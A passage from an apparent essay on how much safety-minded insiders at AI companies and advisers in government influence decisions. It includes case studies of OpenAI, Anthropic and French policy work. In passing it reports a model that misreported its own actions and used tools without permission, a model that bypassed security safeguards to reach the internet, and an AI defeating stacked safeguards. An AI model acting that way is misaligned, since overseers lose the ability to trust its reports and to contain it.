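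The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that domesticated dissenters lose their power because they become predictable. Once everyone knows what the official devil's advocate will say, they can discount it in advance.

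He also explained why conscientious people find it hard to leave. Someone who stops buying a bad brand of car no longer suffers from its faults, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and may expect the war to go even worse without them. So as the policy gets worse, the case for staying seems to get stronger. An AI company employee who fears human extinction is in the same position, because resigning won't protect them from it.

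Hirschman saw some value in this reluctance to leave. If a government can do enormous harm, it may help to have a few uneasy people still inside when the worst crisis comes. But they would have to use their influence then, and people who will obviously never resign have less influence. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if they might otherwise lose the person making it.

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* mostly treated speaking up as a burden, since it takes time and effort. His later essay on the book discussed situations in which speaking up becomes a benefit instead, and he thought people had underrated its importance in those situations. If people like speaking up, organisations will hear more complaints than self-interest alone would produce. But a person who enjoys making the case for caution may also be content to keep making it without checking whether anything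 changes.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Access can also change whom insiders listen to. In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, consulted Daniel Ellsberg, a respected Vietnam War analyst who had worked at the Pentagon and would later leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints Ellsberg's account, from his memoir *Secrets*, of the warning he gave Kissinger.

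Kissinger was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special security clearances. Ellsberg told him that the new information would thrill him at first, and then make him feel a fool for having written about these subjects without it. Within weeks he would think that people without it were fools. Whenever an expert without the clearances gave him advice, he would have to ask himself whether the expert would say the same if he knew what Kissinger knew. Ellsberg said this exercise is so exhausting that "after a while you give it up and just stop listening."

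The insider also has to mislead outsiders about what he knows, so he begins to think only about the impression he wants to leave on them. Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he would eventually become unable to learn from most people in the world, even those with far more experience. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

The problem is hard to notice because secret information often is better than public information. An Anthropic employee who has used an unreleased model knows things about it that an outside critic doesn't. But the critic may know more about how regulators behave or how other industries handled dangerous products, and using the model doesn't teach the employee about either.

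Secrecy also makes it harder to speak out. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, a page on Ellsberg's website, argues that people working in national security feel that revealing a secret is unpatriotic. This feeling makes even insiders reluctant to speak out when they have realised the secret is really being kept from Congress, the courts or the public.

### How far can we trust these accounts?

These accounts are mostly the recollections of two men who turned against the same war. Thomson said he was describing Washington as he "saw or sensed it". He was also explaining his own part in a policy he had come to think disastrous, and a trap excuses him more than cowardice would. Ellsberg published *Secrets* more than thirty years after the conversation with Kissinger. Neither story is implausible, but we have no record of how many objections officials held back, or what happened when they raised them.

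Vietnam is also a biased example, because people study it as a failure. If quiet doubters had talked a president out of some other war, there might have been no disaster to explain, and few people would have heard of the doubters. Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left before the autumn of 1966. If so, Ball did influence events, although he never got the policy he wanted.

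The trap may also have mattered less than other causes. Thomson blamed exhaustion, confusion about what kind of war it was, and the pride of men who had been wrong repeatedly and needed history to prove them right. A doubter who always spoke up might never have persuaded such men. An official who kept quiet because they rightly expected to lose was deceiving themselves only if they also told themselves that they were building influence for later.

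His account is therefore good evidence that insiders can fall into this way of thinking, but weak evidence of how often they do or how much difference it makes.

### Researchers who stayed at OpenAI

A more encouraging case is OpenAI, which used to resist AI regulation and political candidates who supported it. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees say they helped push the company towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. People who had quit over the company's earlier politics would have missed the chance to push for these changes from inside.

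These researchers differed from the Vietnam doubters in several ways. The best of them are extremely hard to replace, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Thomson's specialists lacked this leverage, which Hirschman described, because the government was happy to replace them. The researchers also criticised the company in public, where executives couldn't just thank them for their views and move on. They did so during a run of safety incidents, when politicians and journalists were already paying attention.

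Staying seems to have been worthwhile, but the researchers didn't wait quietly for the perfect moment, so the case offers little support to someone who has stayed for years without objecting.

It is also unclear how much of the change they caused. OpenAI told Curi that it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were adapting to a political backlash anyway, and had begun trying to shape regulation they now thought inevitable. There are also limits to what the company will tolerate from employees. The day before Curi's article appeared, it announced that it had fired three of them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The same tactics might not work for an ordinary engineer, whom OpenAI could replace in a month.

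### What do AI company staff say about speaking up?

Someone keeping quiet to protect their influence is unlikely to say so. Most first-hand accounts therefore come from people who have left or have decided to speak.

Some employees objected internally for a long time before leaving. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in 2024. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that the dispute had finally reached "a breaking point." Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She quit in February 2026 when it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had come to believe OpenAI might no longer be interested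 in some of the bigger problems AI poses for society. It is unclear from either account whether speaking up or leaving sooner would have achieved more.

Others have described limits on what they could say. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* includes his remark in a report on an economic researcher who left with a similar complaint. Staff may also censor themselves in interviews. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and careful employees avoid some subjects altogether. Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to the company's communications staff before he published it, although he said he was speaking only for himself. They may not have changed anything,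 but a writer who knows the employer will read a draft may soften it without being asked.

Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he had little time to fall into the effectiveness trap. He resigned two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but expected the pressure to race would make it cut corners. In his resignation post, he asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

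Two senior colleagues answered publicly and kept their jobs, at least at first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, but stressed that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

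Their posts are evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public without immediately losing their positions, though they may have had more freedom than a junior employee. But a company that tells everyone AI is dangerous can tolerate staff saying so more easily than it can tolerate a demand to cancel a particular model. If colleagues admire Hubinger's candour and carry on as before, he could end up in much the same situation as Ball.

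Staff have also spoken out in groups. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). A joint letter lowers the risk for each signer, which weakens the reason to hold back. Other staff have taken their worries to journalists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

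Leaving doesn't always make people speak more freely. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and posted his resignation letter online. In *Why I Left Anthropic* he wrote that he had wanted only to say an honest goodbye before a period of quiet, and hadn't expected so much attention or any invitations from news programmes.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes something close to an effectiveness trap for a whole company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that if staff think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. In his telling, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and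 eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

Each of those steps could have been sensible, and a company may change its strategy because it has learned something. But a company that gives up a little caution each time to preserve its influence over how AI turns out has the same problem as the researcher with five objections. Its influence is useless unless it is willing to fall behind at some point.

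Zarkesh spent the three months after he quit talking to people at other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists, and says he had hundreds of conversations. He was surprised by how much his views changed, and became more convinced of some of the doubts that had led him to leave. This fits Ellsberg's warning, since Zarkesh had always been free to talk to outsiders but learned a great deal from them only after he left. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just quit a job finds it easier to believe people who say he was right to quit.

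## How can an insider's effect at an AI company be measured?

Researchers can sometimes show that an insider influenced a decision at an AI company, but they can rarely say by how much. They would have to compare what the company did with what it would have done without that person, and they can only gather evidence about what would probably have happened. For a few well-documented decisions, that evidence is good enough to rule out some of the claims people make.

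An insider's effect can't be measured with a randomized trial, as a drug's can, because nobody can randomly assign safety researchers to half the frontier AI companies, and there are too few companies to compare anyway. The emails and minutes that might explain a decision are usually confidential. Most important decisions also have several causes, and it isn't always clear what it means to credit one person.

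Suppose a chief executive will delay a release if at least three of five senior researchers object.

| Researchers who object | Does the company delay? | Would it still delay if one objector had kept quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a delay requires objections from at least three of five researchers. If all five object, no single researcher made a difference, although together they caused the delay. If exactly three object, each objection was necessary, so all three researchers can claim full credit for the delay. Adding up individual effects therefore doesn't give the effect of the group.

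Someone deciding whether to take one of these jobs needs to know how much their presence would raise the chance of a delay. If they would always object, and each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of objecting, the company would delay 69% of the time. If whoever would otherwise get the job also had a 50% chance of objecting, the company would delay 50% of the time. The difference of 19 percentage points is p_self minus p_other in the formula for net value. This difference can be large even if the person's objection turns out not to be needed.

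### What political scientists do

The political scientist Andreas Dür reviewed the three main methods of measuring influence in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008). The Swiss energy study used two of them, asking people to name who had been influential and comparing final policies with what organisations wanted. The third is process tracing, in which a researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps that led to a decision.

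Process tracing works best when it finds evidence that would be surprising if the person had made no difference. If a draft release plan has no extra security test on Monday, a researcher proposes one on Tuesday, and Wednesday's draft contains it in the researcher's own words, the researcher probably had an effect. Evidence can also rule out influence, for instance by showing that an executive had ordered the test the week before. A decision that came some time after the researcher asked for it is much weaker evidence of influence.

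Dür warned that researchers often can't get the documents they need, and that such detailed work covers only a few cases. Both problems are worse inside a company. A government adviser can look for their own wording in published documents, but an AI company doesn't publish its drafts. Some of the best records come out through lawsuits and leaks, and the people who sue or leak usually want to prove something.

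Asking colleagues is easier, and they may know things that no document records. But they often have shares in the same company and friends on the same team. Many also saw only the meeting they attended and don't know whether the chief executive had already decided. Insiders may also inflate their own success when asked about it, as the American lobbyists seem to have done.

Comparing outcomes with insiders' stated preferences can overstate their influence, especially if they want to stay on good terms with management. A researcher may want the company to cancel a model but ask only for another week of testing, because that is all they expect to get. If they get it, a study that relies on their formal request will record complete success. A fair comparison would need a record of what they wanted, made before they knew what was realistic.

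Dür recommended combining the methods because they go wrong in different ways. Accounts of what happened at an AI company are particularly useful when people with opposing interests agree on them. Five recent cases show how much can be learned this way. For each, it helps to ask what safety-minded insiders wanted, what happened, what would probably have happened otherwise, and who says so.

### The removal of Sam Altman

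On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Five days later he was set to return, after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

It is not clear that the directors were fighting about safety, though people often describe the episode as a defeat for AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it an inaccurate picture of the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board and concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts are partly compatible, since a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't trust what the chief executive tells it. But Toner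 was defending her own decision, and OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's findings.

The directors' firing of Altman had close to zero lasting effect on who runs OpenAI, because he is still in charge and almost certainly would have been if they had done nothing. They did obtain the investigation, and Altman was off the board for about four months. But Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their seats, which probably left the board less willing to challenge him. It is hard to attribute those losses entirely to the firing, because Altman had reportedly already been trying to get Toner off the board.

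The employees who wanted Altman back were also insiders, and the evidence for their influence is much stronger. The board had already appointed a replacement and gave way only after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. However, Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for his return, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, which strengthened their threat. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The episode shows that insiders at an AI company can reverse a major decision in days if nearly all of them want the same thing and it suits the investors. It provides little evidence about whether a safety researcher could persuade the company to do something expensive.

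### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned ten months later. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

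OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which was less than it sounded. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by then. It owed the team 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If it had 400 units available the following year, the team's 5 units would be just over 1% of the total. After ten months, OpenAI might have delivered only about 4 of the 20 units even if it was keeping its promise exactly. The fact that the team had not received the full 20% is therefore weak evidence on its own that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because the team was asking for computing power it thought it needed then. A record of the team's usage would settle whether OpenAI kept its promise, but outsiders have had to rely mainly on former staff, who had fallen out with the company.

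Leike and Sutskever probably still had some influence. Without them, OpenAI might not have created a team devoted to controlling superintelligence, or made a public promise that journalists could later hold against it. During its short existence, the team published research and helped fund outside researchers. It failed to achieve what its leaders wanted, but it may have been a modest success compared with OpenAI having no such team. Some of its members, though, would probably have done similar research elsewhere.

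### Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy

In the original 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Time, under the new version the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors rushed ahead.

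Safety-minded people disagreed about the revision. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent years promoting commitments of this kind and now works at Anthropic, defended it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticised it. Counting every loosening of a safety rule as a defeat for safety staff would therefore be wrong in Karnofsky's case, because he supported this one.

The main dispute is over what would have happened under the old policy. The case for revising it is that a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little, and that a rule too burdensome to follow gives staff a reason to decide that a model isn't dangerous enough to trigger it. Against this, the old promise was arguably valuable because it might become a burden, and nobody should expect much from a promise a company can rewrite once it does. Karnofsky knows far more than the public about how the rule worked in practice,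 but he is married to Anthropic's president, so his judgement that the change was wise needs support from someone with less at stake.

The old rule probably had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, as its policy required once it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make certain weapons. OpenAI introduced comparable protections for ChatGPT Agent two months later, which suggests that Anthropic might soon have done so without its policy. But OpenAI had its own framework by then, which Anthropic's may have inspired.

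### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the face of it, the clearest recent success for safety staff came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model had not quite met the bar for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

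The researchers ran tests and reported bad results, and the company then dropped a product it was about to launch, as one would expect if their work caused the cancellation. The reasons Jain gave also match what the tests found. It is still hard to say how much the result depended on the particular people in those jobs, because any competent team would probably have noticed the problem once OpenAI had tests for deception. The people who designed the tests and persuaded the company to take them seriously may deserve more credit than those who ran them in September.

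OpenAI also had other reasons to cancel. There had been repeated reports over the summer of AI systems acting against instructions, and Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes. A model that misreports its own actions is also a bad product, besides being dangerous. Customers who let it work on their files would complain, and the company might face lawsuits. Even if the researchers had said nothing, OpenAI would quite possibly have withdrawn the model within weeks of launch, in which case they prevented a few weeks of harm.

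The setback to OpenAI seems to have been manageable. It said it would concentrate on future models it expected to be more capable, and it released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release when a replacement is close, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if its models kept failing the tests for a year.

### Six weeks of delay, or three days?

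Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is a useful example because forecasters have estimated its effect. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

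The AI Futures Project put the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. With a great deal of help from AI, staff can still look for better algorithms and improve existing models, then use what they learn when the training run begins.

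A rough calculation shows what the estimate implies. If all progress towards dangerous capabilities stopped for six weeks, they would arrive 42 days later. If the company loses only 5% of its usual progress over those weeks, they arrive about two days later, and if it loses 7%, about three. So the estimate amounts to saying that Anthropic will make roughly 93% to 95% of its normal progress during the delay. (The forecasters' model is more complicated, and they calculated the delay directly.)

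At the same time, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. He also suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasts give these waits more effect than a six-week delay because they would apply repeatedly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

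| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
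| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for the waits assume that companies maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also assumed that the longest wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

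The forecasts depend on a model whose builders admit serious weaknesses. It estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a company needs before AI can replace its programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they originally based this estimate on the length of programming tasks AI can complete, without knowing what length would be enough or whether any would. They have since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

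Their forecasts can also change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. They had changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

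An estimated effect of three days can be useful even though the model's date for the event can move by more than a year. The estimate compares two runs of the model, one with the delay and one without, and many errors will affect both in much the same way. The estimate would be badly wrong if the model misjudged how much research depends on new pretraining runs. Lifland thought it understated the delay slightly.

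The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so they have little reason to be impressed by six weeks. But they welcomed the 14-day wait, which suggests that they don't automatically dismiss whatever a company does. Olle Häggström was harsher, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the 14-day promise almost left him speechless.

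### Did the delay achieve anything else?

Amodei's stated purpose was to improve alignment and security, and counting the days by which dangerous capabilities are postponed doesn't measure either. If Anthropic spends the time making its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be valuable even if those capabilities arrive on the same day they would have otherwise. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post that quoted the announcement, said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the delay. An outsider could check some of this by asking in January what had improved, and whether Anthropic would have made the same improvements without the delay.

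The delay might also affect other companies. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, and if they all postponed their training runs, the total effect would be larger than any the forecasters attributed to one company. But if OpenAI was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic wouldn't postpone them.

Another commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend its computing power on later stages. A third replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a brazen deception. That is some reassurance, but a company could time a sincere delay for a convenient moment, and staff would have nothing to report. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, although share prices move for many reasons.

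Even if the delay was genuine, it's unclear which insiders deserve credit for it. In July, AI company staff published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. Amodei called for slower development in September and announced the delay in November. This order of events fits the idea that employees persuaded him. But the signatories had asked for tools that would let everyone slow down, and had pointed out how hard it is for one company to slow down alone. By November, OpenAI had also delayed training its own most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Support for new restrictions was also growing in Washington. And Amodei had worried about AI risk for a decade, so he may not have needed much persuading.

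Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders don't notice. Counting the company's good decisions therefore won't show which ones it chose freely and which were forced.

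Suppose, generously, that one safety researcher raised the chance of the delay by 10 percentage points. If they count the six weeks that everyone can see, they will credit themselves with 10% of 42 days, or about four days. But the middle of the forecasters' range is 2.5 days, which should reduce their credit to about six hours. Six hours could still matter if the stakes are high enough. The researcher would also have to ask whether the rest of their work that year had brought dangerous capabilities forward by more than that, which is plausible at a company whose pace has doubled.

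### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake because they hear about a safety team's work mostly when something goes wrong, someone resigns, or a company cancels a product it had planned to launch. If OpenAI's researchers had found and fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra a few months earlier, the model would have come out on time and nobody outside would have known about them. The public therefore hears less about teams that are better at catching problems early. Staff often can't correct this impression, because describing a flaw they found would reveal confidential information or help someone exploit it.

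Suppose a safety team raises 20 objections in a year, and the company does what the team wants in eight cases and ignores it in the other 12. One success becomes public, as do six failures, through accidents and resignations. Outsiders see a success rate of one in seven, or 14%, while the team sees eight in 20, or 40%. But if the company would have made three of those eight changes anyway, the team changed five decisions in 20, or 25%. In this example, outsiders underestimate the team's effect and the team overestimates it, although both honestly report what they saw.

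Secrecy can also hide failures. A company may ignore an insider's warning and suffer no consequences, and then the public never hears about the warning. So outsiders can't assume that insiders' hidden effects are better than their visible ones. Whether outsiders underrate insiders, and by how much, depends on whether good or bad news leaks more easily. Bad news probably leaks more easily from AI companies, since journalists look for it and people who resign in protest often explain why, but companies also announce safety successes when it suits them.

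Amodei thinks people underestimate how much a company can influence others through its recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, somebody who develops a good safety practice at Anthropic may improve several companies without ever finding out. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Amodei's claim is easier to test than most, because a researcher could ask recruiters at those companies what candidates had told them and check whether the companies'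 practices changed afterwards.

A safety researcher can reasonably say that their best work is secret, but they can't expect outsiders to credit it on that basis alone, because someone who had achieved nothing could say the same. The researcher could show the evidence to someone who has access and doesn't work for the company. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast the company is making progress.

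Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could sample the objections safety staff had raised, including those that never became public, and look up what the company decided and the reasons it recorded at the time. They would still have to judge what executives would have done if nobody had objected. They would also need the company's permission, and the companies that agree may well be the ones that listen most to their safety staff.

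## What does access to officials achieve?

The influence of government advisers, like that of safety staff at AI companies, is hard to measure because most of their work is private and most decisions have several causes. But governments publish laws, drafts and reports, so outsiders can sometimes check what an adviser changed. Researchers have also run experiments on public officials that nobody could run on AI executives. This evidence suggests that talking to officials can change cheap, uncontroversial policies, though usually not by much. Most proposals to restrict AI are expensive and contested, and there is far less evidence that talking to officials changes policies of either kind.

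### The case for working unseen

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues for inside work in government. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and spends much of his time with international bodies and ministers' offices in Paris. He came from technical research and at first found this kind of work "alien and slightly distasteful".

He opens his post by asking who got rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, who convinced then British prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI was dangerous, and who negotiated the commitments in Seoul that led most frontier companies to publish safety frameworks. He often doesn't know the answer, but he is sure that somebody pushed for each of these things. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker, and he guesses that 90% of policy work inside administrations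 is largely invisible.

Because the list contains only successes, it shows that important work happens in private but not how often such work succeeds. A list of private memos that officials ignored would probably be much longer. Charbel-Raphael also accepts that pressure from outsiders may have created the conditions for some of these results. He later added a note saying that CeSIA was not present for the vast majority of them.

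He also argues that very few people make the decisions. In France, the president's office sets the long-term direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide matters such as what the national AI safety institute does. He would rather talk to the two or three people there who matter than try to persuade the whole parliament. But he thinks briefing legislators makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force the government to act.

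His companion post, *The current bottleneck is political will*, gives a much larger target of roughly 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will there is. Both numbers could be right if a few people make any given French decision and several hundred determine how seriously governments in general take AI.

If only three people matter to a decision, an adviser who reaches one of them is more likely to change it than someone who reaches three random legislators. But company lobbyists can also identify those three people.

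### Three ways to run a meeting

Charbel-Raphael describes three stances an adviser can take. In the first, which he calls the bazooka, the adviser delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the official needs that day. This is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, because one bad meeting does little harm. It is riskier in the executive, where the three or four people who matter all know each other.

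A useful adviser listens first to find out what the official is working on that month. An adviser worried about losing control of AI might write a short note on a different problem the official is facing, or introduce the official to someone who can help with it. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. By then the official trusts the adviser and is ready to hear the warning.

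Charbel-Raphael admits that an adviser has to say what they really believe at some point or risk becoming a sycophant, but he doesn't say how to recognise that point. This leaves the adviser open to the effectiveness trap, because every month of being helpful gives them more to lose by speaking candidly.

A commenter called Tom, who works in the same French policy circles, warned that inexperienced people can do harm by playing politics. Charbel-Raphael replied that most of his post was about avoiding such mistakes, and that CeSIA takes advice from people who know politics well.

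Tom's deeper worry was that invisible work has no "correction loop". Nobody outside can criticise a bad memo, and if only three or four people matter, one organisation's poor advice could lose everyone else their access without their learning why. Officials who like a memo may say so, but those who find it useless will probably just stop replying, so the replies an adviser gets will be mostly positive. Tom also thought that trusted advisers feel pressure not to bring up anything disturbing, and so may slow things down. He proposed that insiders explain openly what they think and how they reached that view, so that officials trust them for being right.

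### Counting citations

One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents that will change an administration's AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. This is better than asking lobbyists how well they did, because anyone can check the count when the documents are public, and it doesn't depend on how influential the adviser feels.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, objects that measuring influence by citations from officials gets cause and effect backwards. As Charbel-Raphael reports the argument, officials cite language that was already acceptable to them. An organisation that tries to increase its citations will therefore learn to recommend what officials are ready to say, so a high count may show how much officials have influenced the organisation.

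Charbel-Raphael's description of a useful memo partly supports this. He says its main message is often that the official can back a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same framing. Officials like to cite such a memo because so little in it is new. The memo may still do some good, since the official may not have known about the earlier document, but counting citations can't show whether a memo changed a policy or went along with it.

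The number of an organisation's recommendations that officials cite can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose officials cite ten in a year, of which six repeat earlier official documents, three were already in the drafters' notes, and one would otherwise have been left out. The organisation has changed one thing. Another organisation that makes five unwelcome proposals and gets two accepted has changed twice as much, despite its lower count.

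Charbel-Raphael takes the objection seriously and doesn't claim to have refuted it. His best answer is two examples of CeSIA's work. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was drafting a report on red lines, limits that nobody should let AI cross. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and it largely left out catastrophic risk and loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which went into the draft. CeSIA also worked on the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire, which the G7 countries use to get public answers from AI companies about safety, and made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable. He told Tom that outsiders could check both results, or soon would be able to.

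These examples are much better evidence than a total, particularly the UNESCO one, because an early draft lacked the section and a later draft included it. Somebody else might have noticed the gap, but the working group evidently hadn't. It is less clear what either change will do, since a company can give a poor answer to a question about whistleblowers and carry on as before.

Charbel-Raphael also defends modest requests. He thinks outsiders who campaign for a moratorium sometimes neglect smaller measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, that have a serious chance of passing. Each measure is imperfect, but several together may catch what any one misses. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous failures, and they fail independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them.

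He admits that this depends on the safeguards failing independently. A sufficiently capable AI might use the same skill to defeat every safeguard, in which case three would be hardly better than one. The argument over citations is really a disagreement about whether this would happen. An adviser who adds one more safeguard in acceptable language has done something useful if safeguards fail for different reasons, but if they fail together, the measures that would help are probably ones that no official is yet willing to cite.

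### An experiment on Brazilian mayors

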